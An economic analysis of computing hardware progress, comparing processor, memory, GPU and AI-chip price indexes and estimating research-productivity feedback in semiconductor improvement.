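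| Index | 2000–2004 | 2004–2009 | 2009–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPEC scores, early prices | 42% | 46% | 42% |
| SPEC scores, all prices | 40% | 42% | 27% |
| Characteristics, early prices | 41% | 18% | 14% |
| Characteristics, all prices | 41% | 25% | 12% |
| Official index | 48% | 26% | 6% |

An earlier draft by Byrne and colleagues put the contrast at 43% versus 8% for 2008 to 2013. All five methods roughly agree up to 2004. After that, the result depends much more on the measure of quality than on the choice of prices.

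They favor SPEC scores because buyers care how fast a chip runs their programs, not how it achieves that speed. Once clock speeds stalled, Intel improved its chips in ways that a list of characteristics can easily miss. The equation that uses characteristics implies that desktop chips did not improve at all between 2010 and 2013, which is hard to believe because their SPEC scores kept rising.

Byrne and colleagues also point out that the average list price of newly launched chips fell by 11% a year between 2000 and 2013. If newer chips were both better and cheaper, their quality-adjusted price must have fallen even faster. However, this average covers only chips with SPEC scores, whose typical launch price fell from $511 in 2000–2004 to $210 in 2010–2013. The price of other desktop chips fell only from $198 to $170. The steeper drop among tested chips may simply mean that companies began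 testing more of the cheaper models. Even so, better chips at slightly lower prices are hard to reconcile with an official index that barely fell.

### Flamm's objections

Flamm's main objection is that a chip's price depends on its production cost as well as its speed. Two chips with equal SPEC scores may cost different amounts to make, for example because one has more cores and the other a faster clock. If an equation leaves out these characteristics, their effect on price can look like a change in price over time.

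He demonstrated this with an imaginary market of ten million chips, in which the price of each type of chip falls by exactly $10 between two periods. The chips differ in clock rate, design and whether they have a "turbo" feature. Buyers care only about speed, which all three increase, but turbo is expensive to make, so an extra unit of speed adds $4 to the price if it comes from the clock, $3 if it comes from the design and $12 if it comes from turbo. When Flamm included these characteristics in his regression, it estimated a fall of about $10. When he used speed alone, it estimated a fall of $75, about 7.5 times the true figure.

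The error arises because the regression on speed alone estimates an average price of $4.13 per unit of speed. Chips in the second period are 500 units faster, entirely because of their clocks, which raises their price by 500 × $4 = $2,000. The regression predicts an increase of 500 × $4.13 = $2,065, so the $65 difference appears in the results as an extra price cut.

The simulation shows that this bias can occur, but not that it explains the gap between the real indexes. The average simulated chip costs about $8,600, so an error of $65 is less than 1% of the price, whereas the real indexes differ by tens of percentage points. The direction of the error also depends on the numbers Flamm chose. If turbo had cost $200 to make instead of $2,000, the same regression would have shown the $10 fall as a rise of about $260.

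Better evidence comes from a study by Sawyer and So, which Flamm cites. They largely reproduced the rapid price falls after 2009 using SPEC scores and early prices. When they added chip characteristics, the falls became much smaller, and statistical tests clearly favoured including them. Byrne and colleagues had tried a similar combination and got erratic results. The SPEC score had a significant positive effect on price in just under half of their regressions.

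Flamm also questions the use of early prices. An economist who testified for Intel in a European antitrust case said that production of a new processor usually starts at low volumes and takes three to five quarters to build up. Prices from the first four quarters may therefore be a poor measure of what most buyers paid.

Byrne and colleagues suspect that Intel's list prices for older chips became misleading because large customers received growing discounts. Flamm tested this with internet retail prices for 163 Intel chips between 2000 and 2010, and found that the relationship between retail and list prices did not change after 2006. Byrne and colleagues replied to an earlier draft of his that retail prices provide no information about discounts for large computer makers. They cite a report that Intel paid Dell $4.3 billion in rebates between 2003 and 2007. Flamm accepts that his test does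 not settle the matter, and his retail data end in 2010, just as Intel was ending most of its remaining price cuts.

His own hedonic index uses a long list of characteristics and covers all of Intel's desktop chips. The table shows the yearly fall in price.

| Period | Flamm's hedonic index | Matched-model index from the same price lists | Official index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2001 – Apr 2004 | 50% | 49% | 47% |
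| Apr 2004 – Jan 2006 | 10% | 11% | 25% |
| Jan 2006 – Jan 2009 | 35% | 32% | 29% |
| Jan 2009 – Nov 2010 | 13% | 6% | 11% |
| Nov 2010 – Jul 2014 | 3.5% | 2.3% | 4.2% |

This index probably understates the improvement after 2010. Flamm's equation includes a separate base price for each family of chip designs. If a new family offers better performance for the same money, the gain counts as a feature of that family, not as a fall in prices. The index therefore mostly measures price changes within families. When Intel keeps old prices fixed and delivers its improvements through new families, the index misses them for much the same reason as a matched-model index, and the two are indeed very close after 2010.

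### How much more computing the same money bought

Byrne and colleagues found that the price of a chip with a fixed SPEC score fell 42% a year. The cost of a unit of computing fell much more slowly, because fast chips are disproportionately expensive. Between 2009 and 2013, a chip with a 1% higher score cost 2.6 to 2.9% more.

If performance rises by 20% at every list price, each dollar buys 20% more performance, so a unit of performance costs 17% less. But a buyer who needs only last year's performance can now choose a cheaper model, which saves 38% with b = 2.6. The 17% figure applies to buyers who spend a fixed budget on as much computing as possible, as AI developers often do.

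The equation also shows how fast performance improves at a fixed price, since ln S then rises by −d/b each year. By Byrne and colleagues' estimates, performance at a fixed price more than doubled from 2000 to 2001, then rose by about 31% a year from 2001 to 2004, 28% a year from 2004 to 2009 and 23% a year from 2009 to 2013. These rates are approximate because b varies considerably from year to year, but they suggest a slowdown even in the data used to build the index that shows none.

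Simpler calculations give similar or lower figures. Coyle and Hampton divided processor prices by performance, without a hedonic equation. On SPEC's single-task benchmarks, the cost of computing fell by 13% a year for integer programs and 17% a year for floating-point programs between 2005 and 2015, after adjusting for general inflation. A dollar therefore bought 15 to 21% more performance each year.

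Adams and Sawyer used another benchmark, PassMark. The average score of Intel chips priced between $200 and $299 rose from 3,484 in early 2009 to 11,221 in late 2019. Scores rose about 11.5% a year, doubling about every six years. Chips priced between $300 and $399 improved at almost the same rate.

For comparison, Nordhaus's figures imply that a dollar bought about 85% more computing each year between 1995 and 2006, though he priced whole computers. All of these measures therefore show a slowdown in processors. But in the early 2010s, chips were still improving several times faster than the official index implied.

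Prices of complete computers also suggest a substantial slowdown. Flamm reports that official price indexes for desktops and laptops fell by up to 40% a year in the late 1990s, but mostly by 10 to 20% a year in the mid-2010s. If processors had kept getting 42% cheaper each year, computer prices should have reflected at least part of that drop. Newswise's *New study suggests that rapid innovation in semiconductors provides hope* quotes Byrne and colleagues, who call this a new puzzle and suggest that the computer indexes may be wrong as well. Buyers also behaved as if progress had slowed. In 2016 Intel's chief executive said that people were replacing their PCs every five or six years instead of every four.

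### Memory chips

Memory prices are easier to interpret because memory is a more standardised product. The main type, DRAM, holds the data a computer is working on, and buyers can compare chips by the number of bits they store. The Bank of Korea's export price index for DRAM fell by 38% a year between 2005 and 2011, then rose by about 2% a year until 2016. Prices of flash memory, which keeps data when the power is off, continued to fall, but the decline slowed from 27% to 13% a year.

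This is a clear slowdown that does not depend on Intel's price lists, but its cause is less clear. Micron, one of the three largest DRAM makers, told investors that limits on shrinking memory chips were slowing growth, and it planned to stack flash memory cells vertically instead of shrinking them further. The market had also become more concentrated, with the three largest companies accounting for 80 to 90% of world DRAM sales by 2011, which may have reduced the pressure to cut prices.

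An earlier episode shows how much such pressures can affect prices. DRAM prices fell by 43% a year in the early 1980s, 25% a year in the late 1980s and only 17% a year in the early 1990s. Flamm attributes this slowdown to trade disputes between the United States, Europe and Asian memory makers. New technology nodes arrived about every three years throughout the period, and in the late 1990s the price decline sped up again, to 46% a year. Prices in 1995 were therefore a misleading guide to how much memory technology could still improve.

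Flamm's memory series end in 2016, after five years of roughly flat DRAM prices. The earlier slowdown lasted twice as long, so the series cannot show whether this one was permanent.

### The cost of making a transistor

Production costs are a more direct measure of technology than prices, because they exclude the seller's profit. Flamm breaks them down as

cost per transistor = cost of processing a unit area of silicon × area per transistor

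If the processing cost per unit area stays constant and each new node halves the area of a transistor, cost per transistor falls by 21% a year when nodes arrive every three years and by 29% a year when they arrive every two. The processing cost stayed nearly constant for decades because manufacturers periodically moved to larger wafers, the discs of silicon on which they print many chips at once. They last did so around 2002. Intel expected another move about ten years later, but it had not happened by 2020. Intel's processing cost per unit area rose about 2.5-fold between 2002 and 2014, which offset much of the gain from smaller transistors.

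Intel gave investors two incompatible accounts of how fast its cost per transistor was falling, one in a 2012 presentation and one in 2015. The table shows the yearly fall according to each.

| Move to a new node | 2012 account | 2015 account |
|---|---|---|
| 130 to 90 nm (2001–2004) | 32% | 12% |
| 90 to 65 nm (2004–2006) | 30% | 16% |
| 65 to 45 nm (2006–2007) | 28% | 18% |
| 45 to 32 nm (2007–2010) | 18% | 14% |
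| 32 to 22 nm (2010–2012) | 18% | 13% |
| 22 to 14 nm (2012–2014) | Not included | 19% |

(The 2015 figures range from 14 to 22% when calculated using only the calendar year of each launch.) In the 2012 account, costs fell much more slowly after 2007. In the 2015 account, there is no lasting slowdown and costs fell fastest at the end, mainly because Intel had revised its figures for the earlier years. Flamm suspects that Intel switched from measuring the density of finished chips to using a theoretical density that ignores the extra space their wiring needs. If so, the 2012 account is more reliable for the years it covers.

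Even the 2015 account implies a slowdown once Intel's later delays are included. Intel expected its 10-nanometre node to cut cost per transistor by a further 41%. If the node had arrived in late 2017, as Flamm assumes Intel planned, cost per transistor would have fallen by 21% a year. It arrived about two years later, so the same reduction works out at just under 10% a year.

Other companies reported worse results. Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm and Broadcom, which design chips but pay foundries to make them, all complained that their costs were no longer falling as they used to. A marketing director at Samsung's foundry said in 2015 that cost per transistor had risen at its 14-nanometre node and would keep rising. Nvidia and AMD skipped a node, so their graphics processors stayed at 28 nanometres from 2011 to 2016.

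Intel's costs could fall while its competitors' rose because much of the expense of a new node is the same however many chips a company makes. Factories print chips using a set of masks, which carry the pattern for each layer. A set cost $450,000 to $700,000 at the 130-nanometre node in 2001, and $10 million to $18 million at 14 nanometres. For a product that needs only 500 wafers, the 14-nanometre masks add $20,000 to $36,000 per wafer, several times the roughly $6,000 to $10,000 that Flamm estimates for processing each one. Spread over 50,000 wafers, they add only $200 to $360. The cost of designing an advanced chip also rose, from under $30 million in 2004 to $270 million in 2014.

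Older nodes therefore became the cheaper choice for products with small sales, and companies began adding capacity in factories that use the older, smaller wafers. New nodes still made transistors cheaper for the largest producers, but no longer for everyone.

### Graphics processors and cloud computing

Ordinary processors became a less complete measure of computing as more work moved to graphics processors and to the cloud, where customers rent computers. Coyle and Hampton therefore built indexes that combined ordinary and graphics processors. They had no data on how much each type was used, so they tried several assumptions. The table gives the yearly fall in the cost of computing, converted from their logarithmic rates.

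| Weight of graphics processors by 2022 | 2005–2015 | 2015–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 3% |
| 5% | 19% | 4% |
| 45%, following their share of the TOP500 supercomputers | 21% | 13% |
| 50% | 19% | 17% |

Progress nearly stopped after 2015 if graphics processors have a small weight in the average, but hardly slowed if their weight rises to 50%. The second result somewhat overstates progress, because giving more weight to the cheaper type of computing lowers the average even if no price changes. Still, the slowdown was clearly much worse for work that had to run on ordinary processors than for work that suited graphics processors, such as training AI systems.

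Cloud prices also fell, most sharply around the end of 2013, when new competition entered the British market that Coyle and Hampton studied. The decline then slowed. *Cloud Cost Cuts Simmer Down* (Darrow, January 2016) reported that the recent round of price cuts was easing.

Coyle and Hampton date the overall slowdown to the mid-2010s in their working paper and to 2010 in the journal version, *21st century progress in computing* (2023). In both versions they deny that progress had slowed earlier, but the working paper's own estimates show that the yearly fall in processor costs nearly halved after 2005. Progress in ordinary processors seems to have slowed in several steps, starting well before the 2010s.

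### Prices when competition changes

A price includes the seller's profit, so it can change without any change in technology. Suppose a chip costs $40 to make and sells for $100. If better technology cuts the cost to $32 but the seller faces no serious competitor, the price can stay at $100, and a price index will show no progress. If the technology stays the same but a new competitor appears, the price might drop to $80, which looks like rapid progress.

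Both situations probably occurred in the processor market. Flamm's index fell by 10% a year from 2004 to 2006 and by 35% a year from 2006 to 2009. Intel introduced a new node about every two years throughout, but its rivalry with AMD changed. According to an account that Flamm quotes, AMD's most expensive processor cost just over $1,000 in June 2006 and just over $200 by October, after Intel had launched its Core 2 Duo. With AMD weakened, Intel set out to raise its profit margins from about 2010, partly through higher average prices. Some of the slowdown in the official index after 2010 may therefore reflect Intel's market power.

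Shortages have a similar effect because they raise the price of unchanged chips. Coyle and Hampton think pandemic disruption may have worsened their results for 2015 to 2022, but they note that the slowdown began before the pandemic.

Aizcorbe, Oliner and Sichel therefore warn against inferring the pace of chip technology from prices, even over moderately long periods. The warning applies more strongly to slow price falls than to fast ones. A price that halves every year for five years ends up 97% lower, and few sellers could cut their profits enough to allow that unless their costs fell too. A few years of flat prices could mean that technology stalled, that sellers kept all the savings from better technology, or something in between.

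Better computers help engineers design the next ones. High prices weaken this feedback loop whether they result from physics or from Intel's profit margin, because engineers have to pay the market price either way. But only rising technical difficulty would show that chips themselves were becoming harder to improve.

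## Graphics processors and AI chips: computing power per dollar

Graphics processors, or GPUs, began as chips for drawing images. An image has millions of pixels that need much the same arithmetic, so designers gave these chips many small calculating units that work at the same time. GPUs suit neural networks because most of the work is multiplying matrices (grids of numbers), and a chip can calculate each entry of the result separately. Amdahl's law hardly limits such work, so a chip with more units can do it faster at the same clock speed.

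GPUs were difficult to use for anything but graphics until the mid-2000s. CUDA, the software that lets programmers run general calculations on NVIDIA's GPUs, did not exist until 2007, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI. Developers have since trained nearly all the largest AI models on GPUs or chips built for AI. The near-standstill in ordinary processor prices after 2015 therefore had little direct effect on AI.

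### How AI chips kept getting faster

NVIDIA's best chips became about 1,000 times as fast at running trained neural networks between 2012 and 2022. Bill Dally, the company's chief scientist, broke the gain down in a 2023 talk at the Hot Chips conference, *Keynote NVIDIA Hardware for Deep Learning*.

| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16 |
| Instructions that do more work at once | 12.5 |
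| Better manufacturing, from the 28- to the 5-nanometre node | 2.5 |
| Skipping multiplications by zero | 2 |

A number format sets how many bits a chip uses to store each number. GPUs traditionally use single precision, which takes 32 bits and is accurate to about seven decimal places. Shorter numbers need smaller circuits and less data movement. NVIDIA slides on the website of ACM, a computing society, list the peak speed of its A100 chip as 312 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, 624 trillion with 8-bit numbers and 1,248 trillion with 4-bit numbers. Such rough arithmetic is usually accurate enough for neural networks, though not for most scientific simulations.

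The second factor comes from circuits for matrix multiplication, which NVIDIA calls tensor cores. A chip uses energy to fetch and decode every instruction, however little work the instruction does. An instruction that multiplies two small matrices performs many multiplications for one fetch and decode. The first NVIDIA chip with tensor cores, the V100 of 2017, was about six times as fast as its predecessor on Dally's measure.

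Manufacturing accounts for only a factor of 2.5 in ten years, or a doubling every 7.6 years. This figure probably understates its importance, since smaller transistors also made room for the new circuits, and a chip designer has some incentive to credit design. Merritt's *Heeding Huang's Law* reports Dally's broader point that engineers now have to invent and test something new for each processor, which agrees with the engineering record.

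New number formats take years to spread. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) identified the format used to train 272 notable AI models. Two 16-bit formats were each used in half of new models after about three years and became the default within five. Training with 8-bit numbers was just emerging, and 4-bit training was still difficult to keep stable. Four bits can be halved only twice more, so this source of progress will run out fairly soon.

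### AI Impacts' 2017 study

In 2017 AI Impacts checked whether computing power per dollar was still growing tenfold every four years (78% a year), the rate it had found for the previous quarter-century. It focused on GPUs because they offered cheaper computing than ordinary processors, supercomputers or rented cloud computers, and it used two sources of data.

They used Wikipedia's figures for the launch prices and peak single-precision speeds of NVIDIA and AMD GPUs and Intel's Xeon Phi processors. The best available performance per dollar had improved at a rate between threefold in eight years and tenfold in ten, which they summarised as tenfold every 10 to 16 years. That is 15 to 26% a year.

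The second source was PassMark's list of the GPUs with the best benchmark performance for their price. The researchers collected old copies of the list from an internet archive and tracked the 95th percentile of the top 50, because the highest entries looked like errors. Performance per dollar doubled every 3.7 years, which is a tenfold increase every 12 years.

Neither series slowed between 2011 and 2017. The slowdown appears only in comparison with the earlier quarter-century, which AI Impacts had measured somewhat differently. It looks much smaller when compared with AI Impacts' slower 75-year trend.

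The researchers acknowledged several problems with their data. Some sources gave speeds in "FLOPS" without explaining how they were measured, and two benchmarks gave substantially different results for the same machines at different times. Many GPUs had no launch price, so the researchers left them out. They looked for mistakes when a calculation gave an unbelievable answer, so they warned that any remaining errors were likely to favour believable answers.

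Grace (2017), who announced the result, called the slowdown tentative. A chart that covers a trillionfold improvement is still useful if some points are wrong by a factor of a thousand, but much smaller errors could easily hide a threefold improvement over a few years. Grace was also puzzled that many of the new figures showed computing was cheaper than expected from past trends, the opposite of what a slowdown should produce. The old and new series may not have matched.

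The study also found that performance per dollar in double precision (64 bits) made no progress for five years and then got markedly worse. AI Impacts disregarded this result because many GPUs were up to 32 times slower in double precision, which suggested that designers were sacrificing it to improve single precision. That was a sensible reading, but the result turned out to be important because designers soon did something similar to single precision.

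### Epoch AI's larger datasets

Later studies had more data and found faster progress. The table converts each estimate to a doubling time for computing power per dollar.

| Study | Chips | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, launch prices | Best-value GPUs | Up to 2017 | 3.0–4.8 years |
| AI Impacts, PassMark | Best-value GPUs | 2011–2017 | 3.7 years |
| Epoch AI | 470 GPUs | 2006–2021 | 2.5 years |
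| Epoch AI | Best-value GPU of each month | 2006–2021 | 2.95 years |
| Epoch AI | 26 GPUs used in AI research | 2006–2021 | 2.1 years |
| Epoch AI | AI chips sold, weighted by spending | 2023–2025 | 1.7 years |

The estimates in all but the last two rows differ less than they appear to. AI Impacts followed only the GPUs that offered the best value, and when Epoch AI did the same, its doubling time rose from 2.5 to 2.95 years. That is a tenfold improvement every 9.8 years, with a margin of error that reaches nearly 12 years and so overlaps AI Impacts' range of 10 to 16 years. Progress looked faster among GPUs used in AI research, but Epoch AI suspected this was because laboratories had started to buy better GPUs.

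Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) confirmed the figure of 2.1 years for chips used in AI, using 33 chips with known prices. Neither estimate rules out a slowdown within the 2010s, because both come from a single trend line through the whole period. Coyle and Hampton split the period in 2015 and found that progress in GPUs slowed considerably after that year.

The last row comes from a 2026 analysis in which Epoch AI divided the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter by the inflation-adjusted amount buyers paid for them. Computing power per dollar rose by about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 36 to 66%. Growth was only 6% a year until mid-2024, then jumped to about 100% a year as buyers switched to NVIDIA's new Blackwell chips. The record is short, covering three years and only one change of chip generation.

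### Prices and real-world speed

The choice of price affects all of these estimates. Launch prices leave out later discounts and the prices that large buyers negotiate in private. Rental prices include the cloud company's costs and profit, and may follow a different trend. AI Impacts noted that renting one type of cloud computer cost $1.17 an hour in April 2015 and $0.62 in October 2017, a faster fall than in its GPU data. But cloud computing had been about a hundred times as expensive as the alternatives, which left plenty of room for price cuts.

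Chips that a company designs for itself may have no market price. Epoch AI estimates that Google's TPU v6e delivers nearly six times as much computing per dollar as NVIDIA's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024. But Google pays its manufacturing partners little more than the cost of production, while H100 buyers also pay NVIDIA's profit margin.

Most of the studies use peak speed, which can also be misleading. Training an AI model typically achieves 20 to 70% of a chip's peak, partly because the calculating units have to wait for data. Epoch AI found in 2023 that the memory capacity and bandwidth of AI chips doubled about every four years, while calculating speed doubled every 2.3 years. Shorter number formats also speed up training less than their specifications suggest. NVIDIA reports that moving from 16 to 4 bits makes training at most 1.59 times as fast, compared with four times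 if each halving of the format doubled speed.

Peak computing power can also understate growth. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in many steps) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while peak computing power grew only 2.6-fold. The capacity figure comes from a newer Epoch AI index that accounts for memory and for communication between chips.

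### Two chips, two rates of progress

The measured rate of improvement depends most on the number format. Epoch AI cites a 2019 analysis by Bergal in which GPU performance per dollar doubled every 4.4 years with 32-bit numbers, every 3.0 years with 16-bit numbers, and every 1.8 years with a 16-bit instruction that multiplies and adds in one step. Epoch AI doubts the last figure, which seems to rest on nine data points, but two NVIDIA chips show the same pattern.

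The 2012 K20X could perform 3.94 trillion single-precision operations per second. The 2022 H100 can perform 990 trillion per second with 16-bit numbers and tensor cores. According to Epoch AI, that is about 15 times its ordinary single-precision speed, which implies a single-precision speed of about 66 trillion. The K20X had no faster mode for shorter numbers, so its speed is the same in every row of the table. The last column assumes that the H100 cost four times as much as the K20X after inflation.

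| Format | K20X (trillion per second) | H100 (trillion per second) | Gain | Doubling time of speed | Doubling time per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit, ordinary circuits | 3.94 | 66 | 17 times | 2.5 years | 4.8 years |
| 16-bit, tensor cores | 3.94 | 990 | 251 times | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |
| 8-bit, tensor cores | 3.94 | 1,980 | 503 times | 1.1 years | 1.4 years |

The fourfold price is an illustration, but not an extreme one. Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA's GB300 of 2025 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016. Assuming the fourfold price, single-precision performance per dollar grows tenfold every 16 years, which is at the slow end of AI Impacts' range. With 16-bit numbers, performance per dollar on the same two chips grows tenfold in under six years.

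Both rates are correct, but which one is relevant depends on what the chip is used for. Progress was slow for anyone who needed 32-bit (single-precision) accuracy. For training AI models, single precision was a reasonable measure for most of the period that AI Impacts studied, but tensor cores made it a poor one in 2017, shortly after the study appeared. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) still uses single precision to keep its comparisons consistent, and notes that newer GPUs often support faster, less precise formats.

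The number format also explains a dispute over "Huang's law", the claim by NVIDIA's chief executive Jensen Huang that GPUs improve 25-fold every five years, which implies a doubling every 1.1 years. Epoch AI found the claim strongly overstated for single precision, but it matches the 8-bit row of the table almost exactly.

Once chips have adopted a new number format, progress within it is slower. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, finds that speed at a fixed 16 bits grows by 36% a year. Epoch AI's figure of 49% a year for computing per dollar also excludes most of the direct gain from shorter formats, because it multiplies each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in the format. A chip that is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers therefore gets the same score for both. A developer who moves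 to a shorter format may gain more computing per dollar than the 49% figure indicates.

### Better chips, more chips and more money

The computing power that AI developers buy equals the number of chips times the speed of each, or equivalently, the money spent times the computing power per dollar. Gains in chip speed are easily confused with gains in computing power per dollar, which are usually smaller because better chips usually cost more. In 2023 an H100 was about 3.2 times as fast as the older A100 but cost 2.5 times as much, so each dollar bought only 27% more computing power.

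Epoch AI's quarterly chip sales data make it possible to separate growth in spending from growth in price-performance. The table shows the factor by which each grew, in constant dollars.

| Period | Quarterly spending | Computing per dollar | Computing bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 to early 2024 | 5.9 | 1.03 | 6.1 |
| Early 2024 to late 2025 | 2.7 | 2.5 | 6.6 |
| Whole period | 15.9 | 2.5 | 40 |

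The surge of 2023 came almost entirely from higher spending. Buyers ordered about ten times as many H100s and similar chips in early 2024 as a year earlier, at nearly the same price. The data slightly exaggerate the surge because only from 2024 do they include AMD, Huawei and Amazon, whose chips made up about 12% of spending early that year. But the surge is also clear in NVIDIA's accounts. According to Epoch AI, its revenue from data-centre computing rose from $11.3 billion to $102.3 billion in two financial years.

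Over the whole period, the computing power bought per quarter doubled about 5.3 times. Higher spending accounts for four of those doublings and better price-performance for the other 1.3. After early 2024, the two contributed about equally.

The split is more even between the number of chips and their quality. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year, with the number of chips and the performance per chip each growing about 1.6-fold. OpenAI's growth depended more on the number of chips. Its electrical capacity, a rough guide to that number, rose from 0.2 to 1.9 gigawatts between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, while Epoch AI estimates that its computing power rose about 17-fold. Greater electrical capacity therefore accounts for a factor of 9.5, and more computing per watt for a factor of less than two.

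Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the world's total AI computing power had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. By then it exceeded the equivalent of 15 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. These totals compare chips by their peak speed with 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI warns in *AI Chip Sales* that most of its estimates for individual chips could be wrong by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

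This growth is extremely fast, but it has not been accelerating. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown were not statistically significant and may only reflect a pause before NVIDIA's next generation of chips, Rubin. Shipments of Google's chips were still growing very quickly. Broadcom, which supplies them, shipped about 65% more in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and their combined computing power doubled.

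The price of using AI falls much faster than the price of hardware, mainly because software also improves. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the cost of reaching a given score on several AI benchmarks fell by a factor of five to ten each year. To isolate the effect of better algorithms, they looked only at models that anyone can download and run, where competition should keep profits low, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. Better algorithms alone cut the cost by about a factor of three a year. Cheaper AI services are therefore not good evidence that chips are improving quickly.

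### A slowdown and a surge in the same decade

In the 2010s, single-precision computing per dollar grew more slowly than AI Impacts' figure for the previous quarter-century, but the computing power developers used for AI grew faster than ever. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* reports that the computing power used to train the most notable AI models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010, mainly because of larger machines. Hardware that doubles its performance per dollar every 2.1 to 2.5 years improves only 1.3- to 1.4-fold a year.

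Installed capacity also surged late in the decade. Epoch AI estimates that the combined speed of NVIDIA's AI chips in use rose about 19-fold between the end of 2017 and the end of 2019, and 2.3-fold per year after that. The early figures are rough because they start from a very small base and because Epoch AI estimated the mix of chips from a sample covering only about 20% of them. By the end of 2019, chips of the V100's generation supplied 96% of the total, so the surge came from hardware with tensor cores.

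Even if AI Impacts was right about the size of the slowdown, higher spending and better use of chips made up for it many times over. Computing per dollar would have grown 316-fold in a decade at a rate of tenfold every four years, and about sevenfold at a rate of tenfold every twelve years. The difference is a factor of 46, which is large for anyone with a fixed budget. But when the computing used for training grows 4.1-fold a year, it grows that much in about two years and nine months.

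Most of this growth came from higher spending, and much of the rest came from one-time gains in chip design, so it is not evidence of self-sustaining acceleration. Spending on AI chips rose nearly 16-fold in less than three years and cannot keep growing at that rate for long. When spending growth slows, AI developers will depend much more on how quickly chips improve.

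## Research effort: how much work each improvement takes

How fast a technology improves depends on how hard the next improvement is to find and how much work people put in. Progress may look steady only because the research workforce keeps growing, and it may slow only because hiring stops. Whether a feedback loop accelerates therefore depends largely on r, the ratio of progress to effort. If the technology supplies all the effort itself, r must exceed 1 for the loop to accelerate.

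### Eighteen times as many researchers

Doubling the density of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, according to *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). In the 2017 working paper, Bloom and colleagues measured research effort by adding up the research spending of 30 semiconductor companies and 11 makers of chip-making equipment, then dividing it by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. The result is the number of graduates the money could have hired, so it counts spending on laboratories and materials as if it were people. By this measure, effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, which is about 7% a year, or a doubling roughly every ten years.

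They treated progress more simply, assuming that it doubled every two years throughout. Their evidence was a Wikipedia chart of transistors per chip, so part of the growth comes from larger chips rather than denser ones. They defined research productivity as the percentage growth rate divided by the number of researchers. Because they held the growth rate constant, research productivity fell by the same factor of 18. Total effort over the 43 years was equal to about 250 years of work at the 1971 level.

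### Falling research productivity in a strong loop

The figures behind the 18-fold fall in research productivity suggest that any feedback loop in chip-making could be strong. Transistor counts doubled every two years for 43 years, which makes 21.5 doublings, while research effort rose 18-fold, or about 4.2 doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore came with about five doublings of transistor counts, so r is about 5. The growth rates reported by Bloom and colleagues, 35% a year for transistor counts and 6.8% for effort, give the same answer. (These are logarithmic rates; a doubling every two years is 41% a year in ordinary percentages.) With λ set to 1, as Bloom and colleagues set it, β in Jones's equation is 0.2.

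Bloom and colleagues find that research productivity in the American economy as a whole fell by 5.3% a year, more slowly than the 6.8% for chips. Yet they put β for the economy at 3.4, which makes r about 0.3. Research productivity fell faster in chips because research effort grew faster there. Demand for better chips was so strong that companies kept adding researchers even though each one achieved less.

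If computers had done all of this research, and their research capacity had grown in proportion to transistor counts, the growth exponent would have been 1.8. Starting from a doubling time of two years, transistor counts in this model would have reached infinity in less than five years. Moore's law was only exponential, so some part of the model does not match the history.

### Why Moore's law did not accelerate

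Computers helped design later computers. Flamm describes how cheaper computing made it cheaper to model circuits, materials, optics and factories, which lowered the cost of making the next chips. But such a loop does not accelerate if computers supply only a small part of the research effort.

Bloom and colleagues' figures only partly capture computers' contribution to research, because they record what companies spent on computers, not how much computing power they got. A result from Cunningham and colleagues allows a rough correction. If companies minimize their costs, research effort grows at the average growth rate of its inputs, weighted by each input's share of spending. Suppose that computers take a fixed share of research spending, and that the computing power a researcher's salary could buy grows by 35% a year, as fast as transistor counts. Effort then grows by 6.8% a year plus 35%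 multiplied by computers' share of spending.

The shares in the table are invented. The last column is r times the share, which gives the strength of the loop through computers. That strength must exceed 1 for self-sustaining acceleration.

| Computers' share of research spending | Growth in effort per year | r | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.8% | 5.1 | 0 |
| 5% | 8.6% | 4.1 | 0.2 |
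| 20% | 13.8% | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 24.3% | 1.4 | 0.7 |

The larger the share of research effort that computers supplied, the stronger the historical loop and the lower r, because more effort went into the same progress. In this model the loop's strength stays below 1 whatever the share, because outside people and money were also growing and growth still did not speed up. But r stays above 1 unless computers supplied more than about 80% of the effort. If their actual share was small, automating the rest of the work could make a weak loop strong.

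The rest of the effort came from people and money. Some of that money came from selling better chips, which is also a feedback loop. If better chips had paid for all the growth in effort, each 1% rise in transistor counts would have increased effort by about 0.2%. Multiplying that by an r of 5 gives a loop strength of 1, which means exponential growth. If research budgets also rose for other reasons, the loop would be weaker than that.

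### Other ways to count the effort

The estimate of 5 depends on whose research counts, and Bloom and colleagues tried several definitions. In a narrower one, they weighted each company's spending by the share of its patents that concerned semiconductors. At Intel, that share fell from 75% to 8% between 1970 and 2010. By this measure, effort rose only 8-fold, which makes r about 7. The broadest definition gives a 26-fold rise and an r of about 4.6. Intel's own effort rose 347-fold, which would make r about 2.5, but Intel was a start-up in 1971 and accounted for only 0.4% of the industry's research. All of these values are well above 1.

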